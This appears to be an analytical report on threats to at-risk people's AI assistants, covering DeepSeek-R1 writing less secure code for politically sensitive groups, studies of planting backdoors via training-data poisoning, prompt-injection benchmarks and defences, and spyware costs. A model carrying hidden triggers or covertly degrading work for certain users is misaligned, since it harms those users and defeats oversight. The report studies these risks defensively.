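DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time with no description added, and 27.2% of the time when the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, and "up to 50%" in its introduction, but the relative increase is 43% and the absolute increase is about eight percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases it planned the task in detail before refusing. CrowdStrike concluded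 that the refusals came from the model itself, since there was no outside filter.

In a separate test that came closer to real harm, the researchers asked the model for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application worked, but anyone could open the administrator's pages and see sensitive data about its users. It had severe flaws every time they repeated the request. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

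The 27.2% figure could be due to chance. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 insecure programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 120 descriptions, one or two gaps of that size could easily arise by chance. CrowdStrike reported that several differences were statistically significant but did not explain how it tested them. Chance is a less likely explanation for why the descriptions with significantly worse results included Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, which are all politically sensitive in the same way. The difference in refusals is the strongest finding because it is so large.

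A researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as gersonkroiz tried to repeat the study and reported no noticeable difference in security. The team tested two of the prominent descriptions and a neutral one on 20 tasks, five times each. The researcher acknowledged that CrowdStrike had left out many details and that the team had no security background. The test was also too small to settle the matter, because with 100 answers per description it would miss a real difference of eight points more often than not.

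CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. Training a model to obey these rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and the association may have spread to unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spread from narrow training emergent misalignment. An early account of the tests, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, supports this explanation. It reported that code for a system said to belong to Islamic State, a group few governments want to help, had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. DeepSeek had not responded when the article appeared. The OECD database of AI incidents also describes the intent as speculative.

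The Chinese government has considerable power over DeepSeek, and its rules oblige developers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. But this is not evidence that the government ordered DeepSeek to write less secure code when a request mentions a sensitive group. The effect would also be of little use against an individual, because it occurs only when the request mentions such a group, and then only some of the time. A Tibetan writer who asks for help with a spreadsheet and does not mention Tibet would presumably get the same code as everyone else. An organisation is more exposed, because its software may well describe whom it serves, and a flaw in its website could reveal its members. An attacker would still have to find the site and exploit the flaw.

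Owners can influence models too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares the DeepSeek result with how xAI's Grok favoured its owner, Elon Musk.

### Planting behaviour through training data

An outsider with no influence over a developer might still try to corrupt its model. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, so anyone can publish text that may end up in the training data. Doing this to change the model's behaviour is called poisoning. If the planted behaviour appears only in circumstances the attacker has chosen, it is called a backdoor, and ordinary tests will probably miss it.

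*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest experiments of this kind at the time, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Some of the training documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

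Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impossible amount of text. For the largest model studied, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Gibberish does little harm, and Anthropic itself described the planted behaviours as "low-stakes". Developers also train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive a realistic version of this training, and additional clean training weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic argued that needing only 250 documents helps an attacker less than it seems, because the main difficulty is getting any text into the training data.

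A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) closed part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a harmful action in small agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor survived further training on clean data. In the most successful case, the largest agent attempted the harmful action at least once in 32 tries for about 93% of the test requests. The cue that triggered the action was ordinary text associated with one company. The user's own request would contain this text, so the attacker did not have to send the victim anything. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general tests of ability and almost never misbehaved without the cue.

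This is much closer to a real attack, but the models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants. Larger models in the study were easier to corrupt, which suggests that size alone would not protect a leading product. Developers' filters might, but the study did not include them. The main results also required poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much text as the 250 documents contained, though some effect remained with much less poisoned text.

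The target was also an organisation, not a person. To harm one dissident, planted behaviour would have to activate only for that person and survive in whichever product they used, possibly a year or more after the attacker published the text. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes poisoning of the public web as a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether a developer collects the text or what the model learns from it.

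People who control the training have no such problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes models trained to misbehave only with certain users, to test a method for discovering such behaviour. One made inappropriate romantic advances when the user seemed acutely vulnerable. Another reacted to a combination of what the user said about their job and what they asked. A developer, or a state that controlled one, could therefore make a model respond differently to certain types of people, though these models did not react to named individuals.

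Poisoning from outside has therefore been shown to work only on small models in the laboratory. No one has shown that it can reach a chosen person, and no government is publicly known to have tried it on one.

### Changing one person's assistant

A provider could harm one user without retraining anything, because assistants already behave differently for each account, depending on what they remember about the user and which files they can access. Providers can also examine a single user closely. In February 2026, OpenAI described the requests of someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help discredit the Japanese prime minister and to edit reports on covert operations against critics (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026)). ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign. This person was not the target of an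 attack, but OpenAI could evidently learn a great deal about them from their conversations.

Providers also routinely ban individual users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, according to its *Transparency Hub*. If a government persuaded a provider to ban a critic, the critic might struggle to tell the ban from an ordinary mistake.

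A cooperative or coerced provider therefore meets the criteria of ability and reach more easily than any other attacker in this report. A motive is plausible, since governments have pressed telephone companies and platforms to act against people at risk. But there is no public evidence that any government has altered an AI assistant to harm a particular user.

That absence is hard to interpret, because few people could reveal such a case. The victim sees only their own version of the assistant. Audits of political bias use invented users, so they can detect unfair treatment of a group but not a change to one real account. The transparency reports from OpenAI and Anthropic count demands for data and have no category for demands to change how an assistant behaves. A court document or a leak from an employee would be more likely to reveal such a case, but a gag order could delay even that.

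## Protections for people at higher risk, and the evidence that they work

The protections that companies offer guard users against outsiders, mostly people who plant text for an assistant to read, but no setting protects users from the company that runs the assistant. Some protections try to recognise malicious instructions before the model follows them. Others remove capabilities that an attacker could use to do harm, so that the attacker gains less from a successful attack.

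### Recognising an attack, or removing the means

Software that tries to recognise malicious instructions sometimes makes mistakes. Developers train models to be less likely to follow instructions in outside content, and many also run a separate program that checks the content first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines a detector called Prompt Shields with spotlighting, which marks outside text so that its models can tell it from the user's request.

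Detectors vary a lot in quality. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, as a browser agent and gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered the figure only to 7.6% and its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%, but a user could not have told the two versions apart.

Willison (2026), the software developer who gave prompt injection its name, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an AI system that can read private data, is exposed to text from strangers, and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents theft, even if an attacker's text misleads the model. For example, if a reporter's assistant can read her mail but can't send information out, a hostile email may still mislead it, but the attacker receives none of her data.

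Microsoft has developed a method called FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. The rules control where information may flow within the agent's system, and they apply the same way however cleverly an attacker words a message. But they also block harmless requests that break a rule, so this kind of protection leaves users with fewer features.

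### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is designed to protect users by removing features. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, on 4 June. The setting is optional, and OpenAI suggests it for people with higher security needs or for times when someone is working with sensitive information. The table lists its main effects, as described in OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, updated in early December.

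| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Pictures from the web | ChatGPT doesn't retrieve them |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor | Cannot connect to the network |
| File downloads | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked where they conflict with the mode's protections |
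| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change to its network access |

Most of these restrictions block ways that data could get out. Even loading a picture can leak information, because the request goes to a server that an attacker may control.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful when the mode is on. A reporter following a breaking story, for example, would be reading old copies of web pages. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient but also makes it easier to turn off when they need its protection.

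OpenAI says the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". It warns that data could still leak through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and techniques that nobody has discovered yet. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file could also still lead the AI to give a wrong answer.

The mode would probably have stopped Johann Rehberger's 2024 attack from sending out conversations, but it doesn't restrict ChatGPT's memory, so the attack could still have planted its instructions there. The mode protects against data theft much more than against deception, so it would do little for a dissident whose assistant gives subtly false advice about a border crossing.

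People who use ChatGPT through an employer or campaign group have to rely on that organisation's administrators, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every connected app in managed workspaces. Administrators choose which apps remain, and OpenAI advises them not to allow actions whose results an attacker might be able to see. The help page doesn't mention Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, so it is unclear how Lockdown Mode affects the product that would give an attacker the most.

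Neither the launch announcement nor the help page reports how often attacks succeed with the mode on. Willison wrote that the mode "looks really good to me", an informed opinion of the design but not a test. The design gives good reason to expect far fewer leaks, but we have no measurement of how many remain.

### What the other companies do

Other large developers have mostly added protections for everyone and left the features on. Anthropic's strongest set, called auto mode, has two layers. Detectors inspect what comes into the model, and a second program blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both, but either can make mistakes. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and is available in its products that control the Chrome browser.

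After the 2025 calendar study, Google made similar fixes, adding better filters and more requests for confirmation. A confirmation request removes the agent's power to act alone, so it resembles a fixed rule, but it works only if the user reads it. Meta's Sentinel, which checks what a Muse agent sends out, also limits the agent's power to act alone, but only until somebody takes control of Sentinel, as NebuSec's researchers did.

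### Lockdown Mode on the iPhone

Apple used the name Lockdown Mode first, announcing its version in July 2022 for activists, dissidents, journalists and other likely targets of spyware. It called the mode "an extreme, optional level of security" for very few users, as Fortune (2022) reported. The mode blocks most kinds of message attachment, disables some complex web technologies, and stops the device from joining insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). Spyware has often exploited the features it restricts.

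The evidence that Apple's Lockdown Mode works is unusually good. MacRumors reports that Citizen Lab has seen it block attacks with both Pegasus and Predator, and that Google found spyware that gives up when it detects the mode. The second finding may be more telling, because it means the spyware's makers decided that such a phone was not worth attacking, either because they could not get in or because they feared getting caught.

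No public case shows Apple's Lockdown Mode failing. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with the mode on. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty International's security lab, said he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026). This was still the case in August, when Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) covered a wave of Apple warnings in 110 countries.

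MacTrast's headline goes too far, because investigators can report only the infections they find. The mode's users may also be more careful than other people. But the two groups best placed to find a failure have looked for nearly four years without reporting one, and the observed blocks are separate evidence that the mode works.

The mode protects a device, but several of the victims in the spyware record lost their data in other ways. It does not stop someone from persuading a user to hand over passwords, as happened to Keir Giles. It also does not protect an AI agent that runs on a company's servers. If the agent opens its owner's mail, it can read a hostile attachment that her phone would have blocked.

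Google's Advanced Protection Program, launched in 2017, covers the account instead. It requires a passkey or a physical security key to sign in, and it does not allow the kind of extra password that Giles created for his attacker. Only Google's own apps and outside apps that Google has verified can read a user's mail and files. This would keep an unverified AI agent out of the mailbox, but a verified agent manipulated by a stranger's email would still have access. A version for Android phones followed in 2025 and restricts which apps can be installed, among other things.

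Someone at risk can use all of these together, since they protect different things. Only Apple's has a public record against real government customers.

### How well current models resist

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with its Fable 5.1 model on 1 September. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures are for the previous model.

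The security company Gray Swan ran one of the tests, using a benchmark it developed with the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's American counterpart and several model developers. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. From these it selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, used them in 37 scenarios, and calculated how likely an attacker would be to succeed within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

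| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. The choice of assistant therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors, though Gray Swan did the testing, and other developers' models may have had different safeguards.

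The test also reuses old attacks, which makes a model look more resistant if its developer has learned from them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the rate of successful attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts as 2.0%. The September report gives 4.8%, because the benchmark had changed and gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios, not because the model had become less resistant.

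Anthropic therefore also reports tests with fresh or adaptive attacks. In the coding and screen-control tests below, an automated tool from Gray Swan practised on the test scenarios beforehand, then made 200 attempts at each. The browser test used attacks developed against an older Claude model, with ten attempts at each scenario. The extra safeguards were auto mode in the browser test and Anthropic's detectors in the others.

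| Fable 5.1's task | Attempts that worked, no extra safeguards | Attempts that worked, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, older attack tool | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attack tool | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

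The browser result, zero successful attacks in 110 scenarios, is the most encouraging for ordinary users. But we would often see zero even if one or two in a hundred scenarios were vulnerable, and nobody had tuned these attacks to beat auto mode.

The last column matters most for a chosen victim, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. With the stronger tool and the safeguards on, about seven in eight attempts failed, but the attacker still got through at least once in nine out of ten scenarios.

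The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. The attacker made an even bigger difference for Opus 5, whose failure rate without extra safeguards rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan trained its tool for longer and on more varied attacks. A low rate therefore means that a model resisted a particular amount of effort. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, because real attackers don't know the victim's set-up and risk detection each time they try. This is fair, although a government could practise on its own account with the same product before targeting anyone.

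All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the stronger coding test were on requests answered by an older model, Opus 4.8. One of Anthropic's filters passes requests that it flags as possible dangerous cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests in the test. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered. A user who chooses a product for its most resistant model may therefore not always get that model.

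None of this contradicts the high success rates of MemGhost, the tool that plants false memories by email. Zhang and colleagues tested older models and measured something different from Gray Swan. Gray Swan's scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as data theft, data destruction and unwanted payments, so a model could do very well on them and still save a false note about its user.

### Why a small failure rate still matters

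If each hostile message has the same chance *p* of working, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* messages works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, slightly higher than Fable 5.1's rate in the Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker who sends one message a day for a year makes 365 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. If the chance per attempt were one in a hundred, the yearly figure would be 97%. Even at one in ten thousand it would be 3.6%, which is a lot if a successful attack would expose a source.

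Real attempts are not independent, and published results show roughly how much this matters. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and cover the model operating a computer through its screen without safeguards.

| Model | Success rate for one attempt | Attempts | Calculated chance of at least one success | Measured |
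|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula works well for a few attempts but overestimates the chance of success over many, because in some situations nothing an attacker tries will work. The 31% is therefore probably too high for a stranger who keeps sending variations of the same idea, though it could be too low for an attacker who improves with practice. The starting figure is also uncertain, because Fable 5.1's 0.07% comes from only five successes in 7,124 runs, and the true rate could easily be twice that.

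By the same arithmetic, a failure rate can look excellent to a company and worrying to one of its users. If a defence fails once in a thousand attempts, a criminal who sends one email to each of a thousand people can expect one victim, and each person is very likely to be safe. An attacker with one target has to keep sending messages to that person, and each failed attempt gives somebody a chance to notice.

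That chance helps only if the provider looks for repeated attempts and warns the user. In a 2025 description of its layered defences, Google said that Gemini would tell users about attacks it had stopped. This is useful but falls short of Apple's threat notifications, because a notice that a filter blocked suspicious text doesn't show whether the attack targeted the user personally or came from a spammer.

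### What governments advise

The main official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies released it on 30 April (NSA, 2026). It is for organisations, particularly governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and contains nothing specific to individuals at risk.

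Its central recommendation is that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data. The agencies also advise giving each agent the fewest permissions its task requires, expanding its freedom only gradually, and keeping its work reversible. They say a person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

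Many personal agents break the central rule by design. A journalist's inbox is sensitive data, and so is the calendar of someone hiding from a former partner. Taken literally, the advice means neither of them should connect an agent to those accounts. Muse alone has millions of users, so people's actual behaviour differs greatly from the advice.

By July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more welcoming of AI, encouraging organisations to keep adopting it to improve their cybersecurity, starting with lower-risk uses. It repeated the advice on limited permissions and human approval.

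An individual can follow some of the guidance without an IT department. Someone who wants an agent for shopping can give it a separate email address and not connect it to the account their sources write to. They can also let an agent draft messages but not send them. Like Lockdown Mode, these choices do not depend on the agent recognising a trick, so they keep working when an attacker invents a new one.

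### Help after an attack

Apple customers who receive a spyware warning can check whether it is genuine by signing in at Apple's account page, where a real notification appears at the top, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware*. Apple urges recipients to get expert help. Access Now runs a helpline for activists, journalists and civil society groups, and advises them not to erase the phone because that can destroy evidence.

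Nobody is publicly known to offer the equivalent for AI assistants. Phone investigators rely on traces from earlier cases, but there is no public collection of such traces for manipulated assistants. Users also can't access most of the evidence themselves. Administrators of eligible business and education accounts can review some records of what ChatGPT did with connected apps, but OpenAI describes no such access for personal accounts. So a reporter on a newspaper's account may be able to get help from the newspaper, while a freelancer who uses the same assistant on a personal account has much less to show an expert.

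Personal users can still review the devices and sessions logged in to their OpenAI account and log out any they don't recognise, according to The Next Web. This helps if someone has stolen a login, but it wouldn't reveal a planted instruction, because the assistant follows it inside the user's own session. Users can also read their stored memories and old conversations, which might contain a strange note or an answer that makes no sense.

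Even with complete records, an investigator could have trouble working out whether an attack happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that agents' logs are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured. An agent may also respond differently to the same request, so if nothing happens when an investigator replays a suspicious email, the email could still have caused harm the first time. If the agent misuses its owner's permissions, the log may show only what look like legitimate actions by a trusted account.

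The agencies recommend keeping agents from altering their own logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. Providers could apply both rules to personal accounts and let users give a copy of the log to an investigator they trust. Until they do, a person who suspects manipulation would be wise to save the suspicious message, the conversation and any odd memories the assistant has stored before deleting them. The provider may be the only one able to explain what happened, and these records would help it know where to look.

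## Would a state attack the assistant instead of the phone?

There is no known public case of a government manipulating a particular person's AI assistant, but there is a simple argument for expecting it to happen:

1. Governments and other powerful actors go after particular people.
2. Those people's assistants hold information that such actors want, and can act on their owners' behalf.
3. Researchers have hijacked assistants cheaply in tests.
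4. Therefore, someone will probably hijack the assistants of people at risk.

The first premise is true, and an industry exists to meet the demand for spyware. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries that make up the spyware market. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) reported that the company was tracking about 40 vendors.

The second premise holds only for people who have given an assistant something sensitive, and the most careful journalists and dissidents may not use a personal agent.

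The word "cheaply" in the third premise needs qualifying. Sending a hostile email costs almost nothing, but the MemGhost experiments showed that it can be hard to write one that works against a strong model, and newer models resist these attacks better. So attacks on the best assistants are cheap mainly for someone who has already paid for the research.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a government also needs a reason to prefer the assistant to its other ways of targeting the same person.

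### Why a government might not bother

A government with spyware on a phone already has most of what an assistant could give it. Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes malware that a suspected Russian espionage group used against Ukrainians to copy their iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram messages, location history, notes, calendars and health data. An assistant connected to somebody's mail and calendar would reveal less.

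Many governments don't need advanced spyware either. Some can demand the records from the assistant's provider, and some can take the phone. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* reports that Amnesty International confirmed an infection on the phone of a Serbian student, which police had earlier confiscated when they questioned him. Deceiving people also still works. According to Jones (2026), in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*, the China-aligned hackers who posed as AI insiders tried to steal the experts' logins to learn about American strategy and regulation.

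Spyware is also more dependable than an attack on an assistant. According to Google, Intellexa, the alliance behind the Predator spyware, offered installation at the customer's offices, training, and a screen showing whether each infection had worked. Intellexa also promised a replacement if, within a year, Apple or Google fixed the flaw that the spyware relied on. Someone who sends hostile text to an assistant has no such guarantee and may never learn whether the assistant read it.

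Spies also care a great deal about not getting caught. Intellexa charged an extra €3 million for spyware that survives a phone restart. Google reports that many customers decline this option and plan to reinfect the phone when necessary, because spyware that stays on a phone is easier to find. Two of the malware families in the DarkSword report delete the phone's crash logs. An attacker who hijacks an assistant can't delete the evidence in the same way, because the provider keeps records on its own computers. A provider that finds one hostile message could also search other accounts for similar ones and uncover the rest of the operation.

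Finally, a provider can fix a flaw in an assistant for everyone at once, as Google did with Gemini. Fixes reach phones more slowly, so a flaw in a phone can stay useful to attackers long after its discovery. One set of attacks on Samsung phones in the United Arab Emirates in December 2022 relied partly on two flaws whose fixes, one of them almost a year old, had not reached the victims' phones.

These objections are probably decisive for a government that already has spyware and whose target uses an ordinary phone. The replies concern governments and other attackers in a weaker position.

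### What spyware costs

One reply is that spyware is expensive, while anyone can send an email. News reports often mix prices paid with prices advertised. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation, ranks prices by the quality of the evidence. The Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to break in. According to court records, it paid $1.3 million for eight exploits that an insider had stolen from an American defence contractor. Those eight may not have been the kind it offered $20 million for, but advertised prices are a poor guide to real ones.

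The figures in the table come from the compilation, the Intellexa offer that Google analysed, a Candiru proposal described by Recorded Future, and a price list reported by 9to5Mac.

| Purchase | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus for ten iPhones or Android phones, 2016 | $1.15 million, including installation | Leaked price list |
| Intellexa's spyware for ten phones at a time | €8 million | Leaked offer |
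| Candiru's spyware for ten devices at a time | €16 million | Leaked offer |
| Mexico's 31 disclosed Pegasus contracts, 2011–2018 | $61 million | Government statement |
| Eight exploits sold to Operation Zero | $1.3 million | Court record |
| An exploit for iPhones, 2024 | $5 million to $7 million | A broker's public offer |
| Access to one email inbox, from the Chinese contractor i-Soon | $10,000 to $75,000 | Leaked documents |

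Spyware is expensive to start using but can be much cheaper to use again. In the 2016 price list, the first ten phones cost $115,000 each, while a further 100 cost $8,000 each. Intellexa's customers could watch only ten phones at a time but could switch between phones for up to 100 infections, or €80,000 per infection if they used them all. Candiru charged more for expansion, at €1.5 million for 15 more devices and one more country. Recorded Future infers from such prices that politicians, business leaders and others with valuable information are often particularly at risk. But someone used Pegasus on a student in Serbia, so the cost evidently doesn't protect people who hold no office.

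The price therefore gives a government little reason to turn to assistants once it has a licence, but it matters more to attackers without one. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026) describes Pegasus as spyware "that only governments can procure", so abusive partners, private companies and criminals cannot buy it, though some of them could attack an assistant by sending a hostile email.

Governments can also break into an inbox without using spyware or an assistant, and the i-Soon documents suggest that this cost a government customer tens of thousands of dollars at most. Criminals' tools for attacking assistants cost far less, around $150 a month, but are still experimental. So the argument that attackers would target assistants to save money is most convincing for those with some skill and very little money, who are mostly not governments.

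Attacks on phones that haven't been updated are also getting cheaper. Since November 2025, Google has seen several spyware vendors and suspected state groups use DarkSword, a set of iPhone exploits. In April 2026, Positive Technologies' *Sale of a one‑click iOS exploit* (2026) recorded a dark-web listing that asked $50,000 for an exploit against similar versions of the iPhone's software. Nobody has verified the listing, and it could be a scam. Apple had already fixed the DarkSword flaws when the listing appeared, so the exploit, if real, would probably have worked only on outdated phones.

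In October 2025, Apple offered $2 million to anyone who reported a zero-click exploit, and promised civil society organisations a thousand iPhone 17s, which have a new defence against spyware, for at-risk users (Schneier, 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*, post and comments). If such phones keep spyware out, a government may look for another way to reach their owners, such as attacking an assistant that reads their email on a company's servers or tricking the owners themselves.

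### Does AI make flaws cheaper?

AI could change these prices, because it can help people find flaws as well as fix them. The FBI warned in December 2026 that hackers were using AI agents to automate attacks on governments, police forces and critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Much of the other evidence is second-hand. According to the blog Hive Security, a Google report from May described the first confirmed case of attackers using an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw. YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) reports that Google found an AI system turning security patches into working exploits without human help.

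A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so anyone who can quickly turn it into an exploit can attack people who haven't installed it yet. This helps attackers who target phones more than those who target assistants, because when a provider fixes an assistant on its own servers, users don't have to install anything. If AI makes it easier to attack outdated phones, governments have one less reason to attack assistants instead.

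AI may also help Apple and Google find flaws before attackers do, which would make the remaining ones scarcer and more expensive. Prices seemed to be rising before these reports. ForkLog links the increase partly to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shorten how long an exploit is useful. But most public prices predate 2026, so we can't tell from them whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more.

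Attackers and defenders are in the same contest over assistants. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded much more often after longer training, while Google generates variations of known attacks to retrain its filters. A provider sees far more attempts than any one attacker does, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### Spying, deception and physical harm

The argument for attacking the assistant is strongest when the goal is spying. Documented attackers mostly wanted information, and an assistant connected to someone's accounts can access plenty of it. A single theft can expose a source, even if the provider fixes the flaw the next day.

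An agent can act as well as reveal information, but so can spyware. For an extra €1.5 million, Candiru's customers could buy full command-line access to an infected device, and Recorded Future warns that they could use it to plant incriminating files.

Governments also have simpler ways to use stolen information against people that don't require an AI agent. In 2017, somebody posted recordings of Santiago Aguirre's phone calls on Facebook, heavily edited to suggest that he and the father of a missing student were working with drug cartels. Aguirre, who now directs the Mexican human rights organisation Centro Prodh, heard the recordings on the radio. Citizen Lab later confirmed that someone had installed Pegasus spyware on his phone. In Serbia, a television programme disclosed private messages from a phone, and SHARE's investigators then found spyware on it.

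An assistant offers a new opportunity for deception because its owner asks it for advice. An attacker who could influence its answers might affect what a dissident does, and any bad advice would look like an ordinary mistake. But the attacker would have to predict how the person would react, and the person might check the answer elsewhere. Governments have some motive to try this kind of attack, but there is no public sign that one has tried it on a specific person.

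The argument that a state would attack the assistant is weakest for physical harm. Researchers have made Gemini open windows and turn on a boiler, which would rarely injure anyone, and a government that wants to hurt somebody has more reliable means. Spying that leads to violence is a more realistic worry. Galina Timchenko, who runs the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, was not afraid when she first learned that someone had hacked her with Pegasus. Later, while one of her reporters was interviewing her about it, she thought of Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered journalist whose close associates had also been Pegasus targets. Stolen information about where a person will be is dangerous whether it comes from a phone or an assistant.

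### Why the lack of cases proves little

Past spyware cases give some idea of how long it might take to find out that governments were attacking assistants. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* dates two infections of Stelios Kouloglou's phone, and a Reuters report by Satter shows when the public learned of them. Google's *Buying Spying* gives the dates for Meduza and for El Faro, an investigative news outlet in El Salvador, and Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) covers two journalists who received suspicious messages.

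| Target | When the attack took place | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouloglou, first infection | October 2022 | July 2026 | 44 months |
| Kouloglou, second infection | March 2023 | July 2026 | 40 months |
| El Faro's staff | June 2020 to November 2021 | January 2022 | 2 to 19 months |
| Al Jazeera | 2024 and 2025 | October 2026 | At least 9 months |
| Serbian student | December 2025 to January 2026 | September 2026 | 7 to 9 months |
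| Timchenko | February 2023 | July 2023, when she learned of it | 5 months |
| Two Serbian journalists | February 2025 | March 2025 | About a month |

The shortest delay was in a case where the targets noticed suspicious messages and asked for help themselves. The longest occurred even though the warnings were correct. Apple notified Kouloglou three times between March 2023 and April 2024, but he told Citizen Lab that he did not remember receiving the notices. He asked for an examination only in May 2026. Citizen Lab points out that companies usually send such warnings in batches, often months or more after the attack.

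The table leaves out attacks that nobody has found yet, so the typical delay is probably longer than these figures suggest.

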